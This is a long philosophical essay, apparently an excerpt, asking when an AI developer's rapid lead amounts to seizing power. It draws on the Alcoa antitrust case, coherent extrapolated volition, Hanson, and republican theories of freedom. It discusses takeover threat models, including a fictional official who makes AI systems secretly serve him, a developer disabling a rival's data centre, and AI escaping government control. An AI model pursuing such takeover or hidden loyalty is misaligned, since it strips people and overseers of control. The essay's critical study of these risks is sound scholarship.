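The Sherman Act of 1890 makes it an offence to "monopolize" any part of American trade. In 1937 the US government used it to sue the Aluminum Company of America, or Alcoa, the country's only producer of new aluminium ingot. Alcoa had relied on patents until 1909 and on some unlawful agreements until 1912 to keep out competitors, but it remained the only US producer for the next twenty-eight years.

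In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), Judge Learned Hand first had to work out how much of the market Alcoa controlled. The figure was 33%, 64% or over 90%, depending on whether he counted the ingot that Alcoa used in its own factories and the scrap that other firms melted down and resold. Hand thought that 90% was certainly a monopoly, 64% was doubtful and 33% was not one. He settled on the highest figure, partly because Alcoa had made the metal that became scrap and could consider its return to the market when deciding how much to produce.

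Anyone who measures a developer's lead faces a similar choice about what to count. Halden might have a third of the world's chatbot customers but do nearly all of the world's automated research, and it would no doubt prefer to be measured by its customers. Alcoa's power had limits, since foreign producers would probably have sent more aluminum if it had raised its prices far enough. Hand still called it a monopoly, because Alcoa could do as it liked within those limits. Control over people can likewise be real even if it has limits.

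But having a monopoly was not in itself an offence. Hand accepted that monopoly might have been "thrust upon" Alcoa. This can happen when a market is too small for more than one efficient plant, or when a change in taste drives out every producer but one. A firm may also be the last survivor because of its skill and hard work. Hand wrote that the law should not encourage firms to compete and then punish the one that wins.

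Alcoa still lost the case. It had raised its output from under 42 million pounds in 1912 to about 327 million in 1934, and each time demand was about to grow, it had new capacity ready before anyone else could enter the market. Hand wrote that nothing had forced it to keep "doubling and redoubling its capacity". He was willing to assume that Alcoa had behaved properly since 1912, but he held that it had still monopolised the ingot market because it "meant to keep, and did keep" its hold on it.

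This went further than earlier rulings. According to EBSCO's *Alcoa Is Convicted of Violating the Sherman Antitrust Act*, the 1911 convictions of Standard Oil and American Tobacco had rested largely on predatory behaviour, and the Supreme Court acquitted U.S. Steel in 1920. The Court returned to the question in 1966, in a case about a company that had bought controlling stakes in the three largest firms of their kind, which sold monitored alarm services. According to LexPlug's *United States v. Grinnell Corp*, the offence of monopolisation requires monopoly power and its "willful acquisition or maintenance". Growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident" does not count.

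The 1966 rule could help Halden considerably. Halden bought no rivals and told no lies, and its AI pulled ahead because its research was better. Hand's reasoning helps Halden less, since nothing forced it to let each system build the next before anyone else could start.

Hand's view is the better guide here. A superior product is a good excuse for a monopoly largely because customers chose the product and benefit from it. During Halden's six weeks, however, the new system had no customers, because Halden kept it in-house and used it to build a better one. People who bought last year's chatbot were not approving the system that made Halden dominant, since they had not yet seen it.

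### A monopolist still has a government

Alcoa controlled the price of aluminium, but manufacturers who disliked the price could sometimes use a different metal. Alcoa also had to obey the court. According to Whittemore's case brief on *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1950), by the time judges considered a remedy, Alcoa had less than half of the aluminium industry and the government was asking the court to split it into two companies.

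Hand ruled almost eight years after the government filed its complaint, while Halden's climb takes six weeks. But a faster court would not solve the problem. A country can safely be lenient with companies that win honestly because it can tax them, regulate them or break them up later if they become dangerous. It loses those options once the winner can ignore its courts. Winning fairly has only ever excused a company for winning a market, and that excuse cannot simply carry over to a contest whose winner is beyond the reach of every government.

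The parallel is still useful for two questions that Hand had to answer and that also arise with AI. One is whether a company is responsible for power it did not want. The other is how to treat a company that has taken steps towards power but does not have it yet.

### Power as a side effect

Halden's directors might say that they wanted to cure diseases and make some money, that they never wanted to dominate anyone, and that the ability to overrule the world's governments was a side effect.

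Philosophers often distinguish what people intend from what they merely foresee. Suppose a power company dams a river to make electricity, knowing that the farmers downstream will then depend on it for water. The company would not mind if they found another source, so it does not intend to control them. A rival company that builds the same dam to dictate terms to the farmers does intend to control them, and its plan would fail if they could get water elsewhere. The second company is worse, but in both cases the farmers need the company's permission to get water.

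Hand refused to let Alcoa rely on this distinction. He held that once a firm had a monopoly, the government did not have to prove any special purpose, because "no monopolist monopolizes unconscious of what he is doing". It was enough that Alcoa meant to do the things that kept it in control. The same standard makes sense for political power, if the developer knew what would happen and could have avoided it. If the power company could have fitted a sluice gate for the farmers to operate and decided not to, the farmers can fairly say that it chose to control them.

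Applied to Halden, this standard puts the important decision quite late. The invented figures give the following timetable:

| Fortnight | Research speed | Progress made, at the old rate | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 and 2 | 10 times | 20 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Weeks 3 and 4 | 100 times | 200 weeks | 220 weeks |
| Weeks 5 and 6 | 1,000 times | 2,000 weeks | 2,220 weeks |

After two weeks, the directors have made excellent progress and could honestly expect it to slow down. After four weeks, they have made more than four years of progress and know that the pace has just risen tenfold. Nine-tenths of the total progress is still to come. If they let the system keep running, they can't credibly claim afterwards that dominance surprised them.

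Real developers would be less certain than this. A company that goes ahead believing it has a 2% chance of becoming dominant is risking other people's freedom, which may be reckless but is not much like a coup. If it believes the chance is 80%, going ahead is much closer to a coup. There is no obvious probability at which a reckless decision becomes an attempt to seize power.

Under this standard, not every AI company is seizing power. Good predicted an intelligence explosion in 1965, so every AI company since then could have foreseen that it might win one, but knowing that something is possible differs from expecting it. Even a company that expects to win can still act to avoid ending up in sole control. The standard is hardest on companies that make confident forecasts, because a developer that tells investors it will soon have a machine that can outthink humanity cannot credibly claim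 that it didn't foresee the outcome.

### Rifles in the cellar

A plotter with rifles has not yet seized power, but few governments would wait for him to march on the palace before arresting him. Criminal lawyers distinguish preparing a crime, such as buying a crowbar, from attempting it, such as using the crowbar to force open a window. But most preparation looks innocent, since people buy crowbars for many reasons.

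Hand dealt with this by requiring different states of mind at different stages. Following a 1905 Supreme Court opinion, he wrote that early steps towards a monopoly may be harmless in themselves but are unlawful if they are part of a plan to get one. The government has to prove a "specific intent", an aim beyond the act itself, for these early steps, but not once the monopoly exists.

This rule is sensible for developers too. A company that does not yet have a decisive advantage is attempting to seize power only if it *aims* to dominate. If its own choices have already given it that advantage, it is responsible if it *knew* where they were leading. Without a rule like this, anyone who bought a large number of computer chips would be suspected of trying to seize power.

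The aim is hard to prove. The government claimed that Alcoa had bought up deposits of bauxite, the ore from which aluminium comes, to keep them from competitors. Alcoa replied that it expected to need the ore. The trial ran for more than two years and produced over 40,000 pages of testimony, including seven weeks from Alcoa's chairman. The trial judge believed him, and Hand found no good reason to overrule the judge. If a trial this long could not establish a bad motive for buying ore, outsiders are unlikely to discover why a company is buying chips.

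There may also be no bad motive to discover, because people can acquire one later. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible plotters would begin by seeking much less power than a coup would give them. In their fictional example, the US government puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge of a national AI project, and he gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Later he fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he arranges for future systems to secretly serve him, and he eventually declares himself head of state. As far as we can tell from the story, Reeves was not yet attempting a coup when he replaced his staff, but the coup would have been impossible if he had kept them.

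For this reason Davidson and colleagues want oversight to depend on capability. Writing about factories that could quickly switch to making weapons, they argue that what matters "isn't the intended function of machinery, but what it could produce". They also expect that many people would take power only if they happened to be able to, so removing the opportunity could prevent most attempts. Judging by capability makes sense for a regulator, who has to act before anyone knows what Reeves will want next year, but it would be a poor way to assign blame, since a hospital with enough computing power would be guilty along with Halden.

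A hard takeoff makes the distinction between preparing to seize power and attempting it less useful to everyone except Halden. Police can stop a coup plotter on his way to the palace, after he has finished preparing but before he has taken power. Halden's final step may be to leave a program running over a weekend. If Halden plans to dominate, then building the system is the attempt, because outsiders may never see a later act that they could still prevent.

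### Concentration without a seizure

A few people can also gain extreme power without anybody seizing it. The clearest example is the company in the footnote by Davidson and colleagues, which outgrows its country. If it started with 1% of the national economy and grew by 30% a year while everything else grew by 2%, it would have about a tenth of the economy after ten years and more than half after nineteen. These rates are invented, and no company of that size has grown by close to 30% a year for so long, but one with an AI workforce might.

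Throughout those nineteen years, the company only has to do what ordinary successful businesses do. Everyone who sells it land or shares agrees to the sale and gets a fair price. But nobody agrees to the combined result of these sales. A farmer who sells a field has not consented to living in a country where one company owns all the other fields.

Whether this company seizes power depends on what happens when somebody tries to stop it. As long as parliament can tax the company or break it up, the country still governs itself, however rich the company is. If parliament can act but chooses not to, voters should mainly blame their representatives. But if the company uses its wealth to escape parliament's control, for instance by making the state unable to function without it and then refusing to comply, it is seizing power, because it is deliberately keeping control that it has no authority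 to keep. This is true even if it did not seize power in the nineteen years before.

Other gradual routes to power don't depend on any single company's ambition. The cost of building leading AI systems has already limited the work to a few organisations, and Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs to reduce the number further. Inside each organisation, automated research could then leave only a few senior people with access to the best systems. These people might have planned none of this, but like the chemist, they would have to decide what to do with power that had come to them largely by default.

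Voters might also choose to hand over power. Davidson and colleagues briefly consider a future in which someone has AI so persuasive that people willingly give him control of the government. The voters would have formally authorised this, but if the AI can persuade almost anyone regardless of the merits, their vote is little evidence of what they would otherwise have wanted.

Preventing seizures of power would therefore not be enough to prevent a world in which a handful of people decide everything. Such a world might have no culprit, so the objection would be to the arrangement itself. Slow changes can still have a culprit, however, since an executive coup can take twenty years and be deliberate throughout.

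### The definition at each stage

Halden has not seized power while it is still building its system, because it has not yet gained control over anybody. If it is aiming at dominance, it is attempting to seize power. If it expects dominance as a side effect and carries on anyway, it is being reckless with other people's freedom, and the more strongly it expects dominance, the more reckless it is. If it has no good reason to expect dominance, it is running a business, and Hanson's talk of war does not apply to it.

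Holding the advantage is harder to classify. Halden gained it through its own choices and without anyone else's agreement, which leaves the question of whether an option to dominate people is already control over them. Bostrom's definition of a decisive advantage covers very different situations. One developer might be sure to win a two-year war against the rest of the world, while another could impose any decision it liked by this evening. The first developer has not seized power yet, because it resembles a general who could march on the capital but would have to fight his way in. The second is more like the colonel on Monday night, who only has to give an order.

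The comparison is open to an objection, because the colonel has locked up the president, whereas Halden has left every president and parliament in place. They still pass laws, and the police still enforce them. If control means replacing other people's decisions with one's own, Halden has none until it acts. But Halden gained control in the sixth week if the word means that other people's decisions stand only as long as one allows them to. Under the definition, Halden has seized power only if control has this second meaning. Which meaning to choose depends on what is wrong with living under a power that nobody uses.

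Halden has clearly seized power once it gives an order that other people cannot refuse, in a matter that was theirs to decide. This is true even if it gained its advantage by pure luck, because giving the order is a deliberate act. The order does not have to be grand. If Halden disables its rival's data centre, it directly overrules one company, but it also removes the only other party that might soon have been able to stand up to it. Everyone else loses that protection without being asked.

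## Whether benevolent goals change the verdict

Halden's directors might accept this definition of seizing power but deny that it covers them, arguing that a usurper serves himself while they built their AI to serve everybody. This could mean that they have good intentions, or that the results will be good for everyone. It could also mean that the AI's goals are impartial and do not favour the directors, their shareholders or their country.

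A developer can have good intentions, give its AI impartial goals, or make everyone better off without doing the other two. A sincere director could install the commandments of his own church, which are not impartial. A cynical one could install impartial goals because his investors insisted on them. A selfish developer might still make everybody rich because it would cost so little. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a summary of a later paper by Bostrom, suggests that 0.00001% of economic output might one day pay every human $40,000 a year. That would require an economy tens of millions of times larger than today's, but even if the economy grew only a thousandfold, the payments would take about 0.3% of it. The notes add that people who are forced to take a risk deserve a share of any reward. That is fair, but compensating people afterwards does not mean they consented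 to the risk.

Good intentions do not change whether a developer has gained control over people without their authorisation, and neither do good results, because they come afterwards. Impartial goals might change it, because if the AI does only what people themselves want, it is not obvious that the developer controls anybody.

### How coherent extrapolated volition works

The best-known proposal for impartial goals begins with a man who wants a diamond. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines that Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is really in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his *volition*, meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to make the same kind of correction for the whole of humanity:

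1. The AI models people's minds in as much detail as it needs.
2. It estimates what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". Suppose Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing. The murder is not part of his volition, because he would reject it if he became the person he hopes to be.
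3. It keeps track of how far to trust each estimate. *Spread* measures how unpredictable a person's volition is, *muddle* how much it contradicts itself, and *distance* how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now.
4. It looks for wishes that agree, and considers their strength as well as their number. A clear, strong wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a muddled preference held by 60%.
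5. It acts where wishes agree, and needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it shuts down safely.
6. It works out what people would want in its place, and rewrites or replaces itself to match.

Yudkowsky was still revising this idea as he wrote. By the end of the document, he suspected the rules in steps 4 and 5 might belong to a later stage, and he warned that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

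In the chapter *Choosing the criteria for choosing* of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the proposal to cooking. People have different favourite dishes, but nearly everyone wants food that isn't poisonous, so the AI would prevent poisoning and let people choose their own recipes. People's extrapolated wishes might also call for a democratic world government, or for the AI to do nothing, in which case it should switch itself off.

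### If nobody's private will rules

Two of Yudkowsky's stated aims were to "avoid hijacking the destiny of humankind" and to give people no reason to fight over the first AI. He wrote that the programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. To explain the second aim, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers who are afraid of making a mistake and ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew building the same machine. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless. They could only advise him to distrust his present opinions and include the whole world in the extrapolation, which is also what he would advise them.

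Bostrom makes a similar point with the example of a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist. Each could support the plan because each expects humanity to adopt their own view after enough thought. They cannot both be right, so one of them may stop supporting the plan once the AI gives its answer. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, concedes that this kind of agreement is easier to reach before the AI has produced an answer.

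A developer could use the proposal to defend itself as follows:

1. Seizing power requires gaining control over other people.
2. Controlling people means imposing one's own will on matters that are theirs to decide.
3. This AI would follow everyone's extrapolated will, in which the developer's wishes count no more than a stranger's.
4. The developer therefore controls nobody and has not seized power.

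Yudkowsky supported the third step in a message to the SL4 mailing list, writing that humanity's collective volition is not "an external thing that an independent FAI [friendly AI] tries to satisfy". The volition itself would make the decisions, so there would be no separate ruler to interpret it. In the 2004 document he also forbade programmers to adjust the AI once it was running, saying this "constitutes taking over the world". They could only turn it off or appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no.

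Yudkowsky's programmers would have a better defence than most dictators, because they would give up the right to say what the will of the people is. Dictators often claim to carry out that will while deciding for themselves what it is.

Bostrom also proposed a simpler commitment, the common good principle. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to his book, the principle is that developers should build superintelligence only for everyone's benefit and in the service of moral ideals that most people accept. Bostrom saw an advantage in starting to cooperate early, while nobody knows who will gain most from it. But the principle does not specify who decides what benefits humanity or which ideals people share. Halden could sign it in good faith and then decide both alone. One member of the reading group expected everybody to support the principle in advance, but doubted that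 anyone who gained an advantage would share it.

### Somebody still chose the method

The second step of the defence is the weakest, because a developer can control people without imposing its own tastes on them. Yudkowsky himself wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and the developer would have to make several other decisions too.

Anyone who builds an AI to carry out humanity's wishes must decide whose wishes count. Bostrom asks whether to include embryos, the dead, people not yet born, animals and digital minds. He suggests that the AI could begin with all living adults and let their extrapolated wishes, meaning what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer, determine whom to add. This is reasonable, but it gives the first group power over everyone else's admission, much as all-male electorates once decided whether women could vote.

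The developer must also decide how to combine people's wishes, and a technical-looking choice here can have terrible results. Arbital describes a bargaining rule from Bostrom's work on moral uncertainty, under which a randomly chosen participant becomes dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose 99% of people would use that power to create a heaven worth +1 to everyone, while 1% would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else. If the bargaining fails, the majority can expect:

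0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is worse than nothing, so the majority would be better off giving the 1% the entire future in return for a promise not to create hell. Thomas Cederborg pointed out the problem. Yudkowsky agreed in a note added in 2023, writing that anyone who could miss it, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to carry out the proposal.

The usual reply, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky both give, is that somebody has to choose, since even abandoning the project would change history. Arbital therefore recommends looking for the "least jerky" option. Doing what everyone would agree on is fairer than giving everybody a volcano lair because you like volcano lairs, which is generous but unfair to people who don't want one.

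This answer helps Halden less, because Halden worked to get into that position. Like the people shut out of the kitchen, everyone else can object to having no say, even if Halden chooses the fairest possible method.

What people would agree to is also different from what they have agreed to. Yudkowsky insisted on this distinction in ordinary life. He thought that if Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He made an exception for AI because humans predict one another badly and like to meddle, while an AI might have neither fault. But consent matters even when someone can predict it accurately. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who is awake and refusing, even if she is certain that he would agree after a year at medical school.

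Keeping the developer's own views out of the system also has a drawback. Yudkowsky admitted that if only 20% of people were decent on reflection, the other 80% might vote to exclude that 20% from the process. He refused to prevent this by writing in a bill of rights, because he thought that would be another way of taking over the world. The Last Judge could still veto the result, but a minority might reasonably prefer that the developer impose a few rights rather than leave them to the majority.

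### Whether power would corrupt it

In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 post about singletons, a reader named Chris cited Lord Acton, the historian who wrote that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. Chris feared any government with absolute power, and argued that if a group controlled the singleton, its members would fight over it, and whoever wrote the first constitution would have to turn down the chance to be king.

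Yudkowsky replied that "Acton is for humans". He thought it would be easy to build an AI without the human tendency to become corrupt, although he granted that trusting the people who set it up was not simple. The reply is partly right, since an AI need not want status or revenge. But it is less reassuring now than it was in 2008, because today's systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing and may pick up human vices from it.

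Acton's rule that absolute power corrupts absolutely applies to the programmers, who have such power for as long as they can still intervene. Even an off switch gives them some control, because they can keep rejecting outcomes until they see one they like. Yudkowsky would allow three attempts, and he thought programmers who needed more were incompetent. He measured the influence programmers gain by choosing in bits. Choosing among three outcomes gives log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, while choosing among sixteen gives 4 bits.

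If nobody checks the AI once it is built, a mistake in its goals could be permanent. The developer must therefore either trust its first attempt or leave some people with power over the AI, which might corrupt them.

A more practical difficulty is that Arbital describes the proposal as far too hard for anyone's first advanced AI. It recommends starting with a more limited system that carries out a particular task, such as a "pivotal act" that permanently prevents others from building a dangerous AI. Extrapolating humanity's wishes would come later. But the developer would choose the task, so its private will would rule when it first had a decisive advantage. A developer that follows this advice therefore cannot yet defend itself by saying that nobody's private will rules.

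### What outsiders can check

Even if Halden has installed perfectly impartial goals, the nurse in Lagos has only Halden's word for it. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI’s values are?*, a reply to Hanson, argues that nearly everyone would have to trust the competence and goodness of whoever built the AI. People who discuss what "we" should build tend to forget that most of humanity will not be involved in building it.

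The more intelligent an AI is, the harder it is to verify that its goals are good. If outsiders can't predict what a system with good goals would do, they can't tell from its behaviour whether it has them. The same post compares this with a utilitarian who pushes someone in front of a train. Bystanders would have to redo his calculations, using his information, to find out whether he did it for the greater good or out of spite. Compliance with rules is easier to check. An inspector can find out whether a company gave its workers their toilet breaks, but not whether its policy on breaks was the best one for humanity.

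Halden may be telling the truth when it says the goals are impartial, even if it can't prove this to outsiders. But one of Yudkowsky's two aims was to give people no reason to fight over the first AI, and impartial goals can achieve this only if people believe in them. A foreign government that sees Halden pulling ahead and can't verify the goals has the same reason to bomb its data centres whether or not they are impartial.

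Halden could publish its code and invite inspectors, which would help if the inspectors could understand what they saw. It could also make simple promises that outsiders can check, such as leaving its rival's computers alone. Such promises are easier to trust than a promise to do what humanity would want, but they give the AI less freedom to do good.

### Law instead of shared values

Hanson thought people worried too much about AI values. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compared the arrival of very capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees care much more about whether their property is safe and whether they can afford what they like than about how the locals answer surveys on moral values. He had expected in 2008 that AIs would respect human property to keep the peace among themselves, and he now concluded that a shared law mattered more than shared values.

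This plan requires far less of the developer than Yudkowsky's does. The developer does not have to discover what humanity would want, and parliaments can keep changing the law as people change their minds.

But the robots need a reason to obey the law. Hanson's retired people are safe if many robots need the law for protection from one another, but after a hard takeoff there may be only one robot. A reader of *Prefer Law to Values* objected that the law would have to include effective ways to stop anyone centralising power, which competition among AIs might provide but a singleton would not. The reply to Hanson about checking an AI's values largely agreed with him but conceded that values may matter most if the first AI is so powerful that only its programmer has a say.

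In Halden's world, the law would survive only if the AI's goals included respect for it. Hanson's argument therefore works quite well as advice about which goals to install. An AI that obeys existing laws leaves more decisions with the people who already make them, and courts can often tell whether it has obeyed. But this advice doesn't help people whose laws are cruel, and the developer still chooses which laws the AI will respect.

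### Controlling the whole future

Both plans would also affect people not yet born. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that fear of AI can lead people to want extreme control over the universe if they trust neither nature nor intelligence to produce good values. He thinks they should take seriously the wariness that civilisation has built up towards anyone who seeks such control.

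Carlsmith takes up Hanson's argument that human values have always changed a great deal, mostly through competition and circumstance rather than careful reasoning. If so, even a future without AI might look worthless to people alive today. Anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to control the values of later humans as well as those of AIs. Carlsmith imagines a boulder that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips, unless somebody diverts it to create Bill, who believes in moral duties. Diverting the boulder brainwashes nobody, because Sally does not exist yet, but he still asks whether the person who diverts it is "playing too much God".

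Yudkowsky meant his proposal to avoid this problem by leaving room for moral progress. If the ancient Greeks had used it, the AI might have worked out that Aristotle would reject slavery after hearing better arguments. But if Hanson is right about history, many modern values came from something other than argument, and extrapolating from Greek values might have prevented them. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates how much modern values would horrify the Greeks on reflection. He also points out that almost any creature is glad that nobody replaced it with one holding different values, so it proves little that modern people are glad the Greeks didn't prevent theirs.

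The worry is therefore less serious for an AI that only prevents disasters than for one that guides the future in a particular direction. Parents and parliaments also influence people who come later, but those people can usually change course. Yudkowsky's sixth step is meant to preserve that ability, but whether it would depends on a system that the developer designed and nobody else chose.

### The same goals, installed twice

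Two more invented developers, Corrie and Dunmore, show how much the method of installation matters. They live in separate but otherwise identical worlds, and each has an AI that could overrule everybody. Corrie publishes its plan to install coherent extrapolated volition, spends two years answering critics, and goes ahead only after winning a worldwide vote, which is assumed for now to be possible and fair. Dunmore installs the same code in secret. Both AIs then prevent the same wars, cure the same diseases and leave people free to make their own everyday choices.

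People in the two worlds are equally healthy and safe, and neither developer has favoured itself. But Corrie would have stopped if the vote had gone the other way, while Dunmore would have carried on whatever anyone thought. Similarly, a neighbour who takes your car without asking has not treated it as yours, even if they return it with a full tank.

Even if the outcomes are identical, Dunmore also took a greater risk. Critics had two years before the vote to find mistakes in Corrie's plan, as Cederborg found one in the bargaining rule. Dunmore risked everyone else's future on code that only its own staff could check, so it was lucky if the code turned out to be just as good.

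Dunmore has one good reply, which is that its AI will work out what humanity would want and shut itself down if people would rather not have such an AI. Dunmore could say that this gives everyone a veto, including people who would never have bothered to vote. But the AI would predict people's answer from its own model of them, using a method that Dunmore chose, without asking them. Dunmore would therefore still be seizing power, even with the promise to shut the AI down.

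Dunmore has therefore seized power, even if only for a weekend. It deliberately decided who or what would have the final say over everyone, without asking, and that was not its decision to make. The impartial goals make this far less bad than installing a tyrant, and they might help to justify it in an emergency. Dunmore may also have no more power than anyone else after it gives up the off switch. But the impartial goals didn't give Dunmore the authority to make the decision.

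Corrie's position is better but not perfect, since some people will have voted no. Those people could still argue their case and have their votes counted, a chance Dunmore gave no one. Halden's whole climb takes six weeks, so to follow Corrie's example it would have had to ask people before its research started to speed up.

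## Power that is held but not used

Suppose Halden completes its six-week climb and then does nothing with its advantage. The directors keep the new system in a locked building, go on selling last year's chatbot and give no orders. The nurse in Lagos goes to work as usual. Nobody has stopped her from doing anything, and perhaps nobody ever will. If Halden has wronged her, it did so only by becoming able to stop her whenever it likes.

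### The kindly master

A slave whose master never interferes with him, whether from kindness or laziness, is still a slave, even if he picks his own work, goes where he pleases and marries whom he wants. Many philosophers hold that people are free as long as nobody prevents them from doing what they choose, an idea known as negative liberty. By that measure, this slave is about as free as someone who has no master.

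The philosopher Philip Pettit built a theory of freedom around such cases in *Republicanism* (1997) and revised it in *On the People's Terms* (2012). The name has nothing to do with the American party. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, connects the idea with a tradition that runs from ancient Rome to the revolutions of seventeenth-century England and eighteenth-century America and France. Republicans of this kind hold that to be free is to live without domination. By Pettit's 1997 definition, one person dominates another to the extent that three things are true:

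1. The first person is able to interfere with the second.
2. They can do so arbitrarily, meaning at their own pleasure, with nothing forcing them to consider the other's interests or opinions.
3. The interference affects choices that the other person could otherwise make.

The definition mentions only what someone is *able* to do. Pettit compares the slave to a horse whose rider has let the reins go slack, so that it goes where it likes until the rider wants to go somewhere else. He also compares the slave to someone walking through open doors, any of which a doorkeeper could shut.

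Interference does not always involve domination. Thomas Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) retells Pettit's example of a man who is trying to drink less. He gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it only at a day's notice. When he asks for a drink and she refuses, she interferes with him, but on his terms. If she kept the key out of spite or kindness rather than on his terms, she would dominate him. By 2012 Pettit had replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled" in his account of domination, and he insisted that a free person does not depend on anyone's will, "even the goodwill of others".

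For this reason republicans do not object to all government. A state can tax and imprison people without dominating them if the people control it through elections, courts, protest and, as a last resort, revolt. Pettit also offers a rough way to recognise freedom, which he calls the eyeball test. Free people can look one another in the eye without having reason to fear or defer to the other because of the other's power to interfere.

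The nurse fails this test with Halden's directors, although she may not know it. People usually have a fair idea of who could ruin them, but Halden built its system in secret in six weeks. She might look a director in the eye cheerfully and still have a *reason* for deference, just as a man on a bridge that is about to collapse has a reason to get off, whether or not he has noticed the cracks.

Domination does not by itself settle who is to blame. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, point out that slavery in the American South depended on many people besides the masters, including northerners who enforced the Fugitive Slave Act. Some masters had mixed feelings about their position. The chemist who accidentally discovers an irresistible weapon dominates everyone for an afternoon through no fault of her own. Halden is at fault because it built its advantage on purpose,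 but its investors and any officials who chose to ignore it share the responsibility.

### Locke on the attempt

Locke was harsher than Pettit about people who seek such power. In section 17 of the *Second Treatise*, he argued that anyone who tries to get another person into his absolute power enters a state of war with him. He thought that if a man wants me wholly in his power without my consent, I should expect him to treat me as he pleases once he has me there, and to kill me if he wants to. In section 18 he concluded that I may kill a thief who has not hurt me, since I have no reason to think that someone who would take my liberty by force would leave me anything else.

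Hanson made a similar accusation in 2008. Yudkowsky's reply that nobody had stabbed anyone would not have persuaded Locke, who held that a state of war begins before the first injury. Locke also thought a thief's stated purpose made no difference, because the victim cannot test it and may be killed before learning whether it was true.

But Locke's argument is about the attempt to gain power, so it applies to a developer that builds a system in order to dominate, and not directly to one that becomes dominant by accident. It also depends on a guess about motives, since Locke assumed that anyone who wanted absolute power over him would use it to force him into something. A developer might instead want the power to keep it from someone worse, though Locke's potential victim could reasonably answer that any thief would claim the same. Still, Locke bases the victim's right to resist on what the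 stranger will probably do, whereas Pettit considers a slave unfree even if the master will certainly do nothing.

### Pets of a friendly AI

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that computers might one day get control and never give it back, and that "if we're lucky" they might keep people as pets. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), Robert Sparrow uses Pettit's theory to argue that this would be a disaster even if the computers were devoted to their pets. People would be like a dog with a kind owner, free to roam the house only while the owner allows it.

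Sparrow considers several ways a friendly AI might avoid dominating people. It might interfere only for their own good, but he answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. It might instead ask people what they want and carry out their decisions. He finds this more promising, but thinks power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", meaning that people can stop it when the reasons given for using it fail to convince them. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but the researchers who worry most about superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow it.

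The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI that will certainly never want to act against humanity. He admits that this case pushes republican ideas about freedom to their limits. He answers that such an AI still *could* harm people if it wanted to, so they would depend on its wishes. To keep them free, its designers would have to make it incapable of wanting to harm them, and he doubts that anyone could do this to a superintelligence. Fixing its wishes permanently would also be dangerous, because its idea of what is good for people might diverge from theirs. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, people should reconsider researching AI at all, though he allows that there might be circumstances in which they should agree to become an AI's pets.

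Sparrow treats the AI as the master. If the AI obeys Halden, the masters are Halden's directors, and Sparrow's argument becomes easier to make because he no longer has to decide whether a machine that can never want to do harm still dominates anyone. Directors can change their minds. They also retire, sell their shares and die, and their successors will have the same power but may not share their scruples.

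Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God, who, as many philosophers describe him, could interfere in anyone's life and could not be removed from power. If such power is enough to make a friendly AI unwelcome, then people should also hope that God does not exist, however good he would be. Luck expects many readers to reject that conclusion, and suggests that people should want *optimal* freedom instead of as much freedom as possible. They would then accept a dominator that interfered only when it was right to do so.

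To support this, Luck imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. In one version, an AI that cannot act against human interests fails to stop the slaughter. In the other, an AI that can dominate humanity prevents it. Luck thinks the second future is better. He also mentions Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should have some unchecked power over their children, because removing all of it would destroy the intimacy that children need.

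Luck has shown that the benefits of domination can outweigh its drawbacks, but he accepts that it has drawbacks. His examples also fit Halden rather badly. He describes a ruler who interferes only for the right reasons, but admits he is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be one. There is even less reason to be confident in a company's board. Parents' power over their children ends when the children grow up, and neighbours or courts can step in when a parent is cruel, but Halden's power may never end, and nobody could step in to protect the people under it.

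Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, object that letting an AI decide how much freedom people need is highly problematic even if people understand how it works, and more so if they don't. People under Halden would mainly know its advertising, while believers who trust God think they know something about his character.

### What a small chance adds up to

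Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend negative liberty, think Pettit has misdescribed what is wrong with the slave's position. They think unused power reduces other people's freedom only in proportion to the chance that somebody will use it. Kramer's example is a gentle giant who is strong and clever enough to rule his neighbours but hates the idea and keeps to himself. Kramer thinks that if there is no chance the giant will give orders, his neighbours are as free as they would be without him.

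Carter and Kramer can explain why most slaves with kind masters are unfree, because they measure freedom by the combinations of things a person can do. A slave who has to flatter his master to be left alone can speak his mind or have his evenings free, but he can't do both. Real masters also die, lose their tempers or run into debt, so the chance of interference is seldom close to zero.

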